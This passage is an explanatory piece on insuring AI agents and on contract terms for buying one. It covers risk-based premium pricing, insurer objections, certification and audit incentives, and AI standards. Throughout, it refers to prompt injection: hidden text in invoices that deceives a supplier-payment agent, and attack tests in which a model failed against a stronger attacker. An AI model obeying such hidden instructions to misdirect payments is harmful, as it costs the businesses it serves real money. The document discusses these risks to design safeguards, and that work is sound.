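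Running the system costs less than one cent per session in blockchain fees and adds less than a tenth of a second per action. The main expense is the deposit. The design requires the provider to deposit only enough for one payout at the start. If the same hidden text deceived the agents of 2,000 builders, the provider would owe $80 million, and later claimants would have to wait for it to add money. Despite its name, the scheme is closer to a performance bond than to insurance, because the provider puts up its own money and nobody pools the risk.

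The scheme also assumes that the provider installs the recording software properly and that the agent cannot bypass it. Software that can check a payment against a list afterwards can usually check it beforehand and block it. The deposit is therefore most useful to the construction company as a guarantee that the provider's payee list works.

### Pricing an agent by its behaviour

An insurer that charges every user of a product the same price ignores how they use it. The same agent might do no harm in a test environment and lose a fortune at a bank. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose basing the price on the customer, the task and a record of the agent's actions. Their method uses fixed rules, so customers and insurers can check it:

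1. Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, messaging, paying or deleting.
2. It scores the action on five measures: how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain its result is, how late it comes in the task, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. The score for irreversibility multiplies the others, so merely reading a file adds no risk.
3. It combines the average score with the scores of the riskiest actions and converts the result into a probability of a claim.
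4. It estimates the size of the loss from the customer's business and applies the terms of the policy.

The expected claim is

L = p · v · (1 − ρ) · E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a claim and S is the size of the loss. The customer pays the first D dollars and a share ρ of the rest, and C is the policy's limit. The factor v lowers the estimate when the record does not clearly tie the loss to the agent. Suppose the invoice agent has a 1% chance of losing $40,000, the deductible is $5,000, the construction company pays 10% of the rest, and the record is clear. The expected claim is 0.01 × 0.9 × $35,000, or $315. The insurer then adds a margin and a charge for its worst losses.

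In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, the method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. The simulation favors the method because the researchers used their own scoring rules to generate the losses that the method then priced. The pricing also relied on the actions the agent took in each task, which an insurer setting a premium in advance would have to predict. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but does not show that the dollar amounts are right. Xu and colleagues had no real insurance claims to compare them with.

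The risk score was also tested on 5,000 real coding tasks. It was higher for a failed task than for a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for sorting thousands of tasks into groups but not for judging any one of them.

On 1,000 real coding records with estimated losses, better pricing alone did not reduce the worst losses. Also using the score to decide which actions to review or block reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but had to review 51.3% of tasks, compared with 18.8% when using the score. An insurer that wants safer agents therefore has to require controls as well as charge accurate prices.

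The method works only for agents with a defined job and limited permissions, such as the agent that pays suppliers, because the insurer needs comparable records. It does not work for a general assistant that can do anything its user asks.

### Objections to relying on insurers

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, and agents have a short history that quickly goes out of date. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that every new risk starts without such data, and that insurers can cheaply test an agent by attacking it. Early nuclear insurers also had very little data, but their estimate of one serious incident per 400 reactor-years proved to be the right order of magnitude. A government report had estimated one per 20,000. Unlike reactors, however, agents face attackers who try to deceive them, for example by rewriting invoices. Claude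 Opus 5 resisted one automated attacker almost completely but failed against a stronger one, so an insurer that relied on the first test would have charged far too little.

Losses that hit many clients at once are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 builders who use the same agent. In a normal year they lose an average of $200 each, but once in 100 years a shared flaw costs each of them $40,000. The fair premium is about $600 each, which brings in $1.2 million a year, and the bad year costs $80 million. Signing ten times as many builders multiplies both figures by ten. Xu and colleagues prove that, in general, adding clients cannot remove this kind of risk.

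For now, insurers protect themselves by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. This exclusion leaves the customer with the loss, and to apply it, an insurer needs logs detailed enough to determine whether the model or the vendor's software caused the failure. Trout and colleagues want insurers to track how many clients depend on each model and to pay for research into how to stop failures from spreading. An insurer could then limit how many clients it covers that rely on the same model, which seems better than refusing to cover model failures.

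Insurance can also make a company careless, an effect known as moral hazard. Trout accepts this but argues that insurance can still reduce harm when companies would otherwise have too little reason to be careful, for example because they could not pay for the damage. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured businesses and by 250% across the economy. This is encouraging, but the businesses that bought insurance may already have been more careful.

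Trout concedes that a liability insurer sometimes gains more from using lawyers than from improving safety. After some cyber attacks, lawyers provided by insurers have stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings might have become evidence of negligence. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that encourage safety. Trout proposes to address the problem by making liability clearer and requiring companies to disclose incidents, which relies on lawmakers as well as insurers.

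Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI disasters that cost more than $50 billion. They suggest a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens, and government support. Gabriel Weil adds that an insurer cannot be made to pay more than it has, so its premiums will not reflect the risk of larger losses. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he proposes keeping public oversight for these risks and making all the leading developers share the cost of a disaster that any of them caused.

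Weil mainly criticises private certification. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors, and Connecticut will test a voluntary scheme with up to five such organisations. Under these schemes and the one Hadfield and Clark propose, developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities chose and paid their credit-rating agencies, which gave the agencies a reason to be lenient. Weil argues that to spot lenient auditors and revoke their licences, the government would need the same expertise it was trying to get from them.

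Supporters of private certification point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark people trust even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil replies that the laboratory earned its reputation while it worked for fire insurers, who lost money when it was wrong. Weil adds that people who buy a toaster want it to be safe because they will use it themselves, whereas a rogue agent may harm strangers. Weil would make developers buy liability insurance, so that the insurers judging safety would pay when they were wrong.

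Weil's test is worth applying to AIUC, which offers the standard, the audits and the insurance. AIUC has a reason to be strict if it bears part of the losses, but if other insurers bear them all, it is in much the same position as a rating agency. A company that relies on AIUC's certificate should ask whether AIUC bears any of the losses.

### What corporate buyers ask of vendors

Surveys show that companies worry about agents but reveal little about what they demand from vendors. Trout and colleagues cite one in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors, and another in which more than 90% wanted insurance for generative AI. They also contrast a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their clients managed AI risk adequately with one in which only one in five businesses said they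 had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The study does not give sample sizes for any of these surveys, and the respondents in the last two were different groups answering different questions.

Published standards are more specific. A buyer can ask a vendor to follow one of four main standards:

| Standard | Issuer | Certification available | Updates | Minimum test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
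| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Yes | Every few years | No |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | No | Every few years | No |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Yes | Not known | No |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Yes | Quarterly | Yes, with quarterly tests |

The standards differ most in how detailed their requirements are. For invented information, ISO 42001 has only a general rule about checking that a system works, while AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards, such as showing users the sources of an answer, and requires the system to pass third-party tests. This comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, who disclose that some of them were AIUC employees. They also note that AIUC-1 is more burdensome than the others and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models or cloud services. The comparison does not cover whether certified agents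 cause fewer losses.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask about both kinds of assurance. Questions about access controls and human approval concern enforced limits. Tests of how often an agent invents facts or obeys hidden instructions measure the combined effect of its safety training and any filters around the model. Incident logs, response plans and a named person in charge of AI risk are accountability measures.

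They also mention a "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, see private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. The agent that pays suppliers does all three, because it reads strangers' invoices, sees bank details and moves money. To follow the rule, the construction company could let the agent prepare payments and have a person release them, but staff would then have to spend time on every invoice. Limiting the agent to a payee list would still break the rule, but it would give much of the same protection for less work.

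### A contract for the agent that pays suppliers

If the construction company buys its agent from a vendor, the contract could combine both kinds of assurance:

| Contract term | Type of requirement | How the company can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The software blocks payments to unlisted accounts and payments above the weekly cap | Enforced limit | Attempt both before launch and after any change in permissions |
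| The agent cannot edit the supplier list | Enforced limit | Use the agent's login to try to add an account |
| Hidden instructions succeed in no more than an agreed share of test invoices | Trained safety, plus any filters | Have an independent tester use a named attack tool and a fixed number of attempts, every quarter |
| The vendor gives notice before it changes the model | Accountability | Compare the model versions in the log with the notices |
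| The vendor sends a hash of the log to the company's bank every hour | Accountability | Recalculate the hashes, and compare the log with the bank statement |
| The vendor reports similar failures at other customers within three days | Accountability | Have an auditor sample the vendor's incident records |
| The vendor repays unauthorised payments up to $1 million and insures that promise | Accountability | Read the policy's exclusions and ask the insurer to confirm the limit |

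The vendor's duty to report failures elsewhere is the hardest term to check, because the company can't know about an incident the vendor never recorded.

A vendor's liability insurance normally pays only what the vendor legally owes, so the vendor must first accept liability for the loss in its contract. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic capped their liability at twelve months of fees. Under that cap, a vendor charging $1,000 a month would owe only $12,000 of a $40,000 loss. Even a $50 million policy would not cover the other $28,000 unless the contract raised the cap.

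The company should also ask whether the vendor's other customers share the policy's limit. If the same flaw cost 2,000 builders $40,000 each, a shared $50 million policy would pay each of them at most $25,000.

A small builder may not be able to get a large vendor to change its standard contract. The builder can still ask its own bank to block payments to unlisted accounts without the vendor's agreement.
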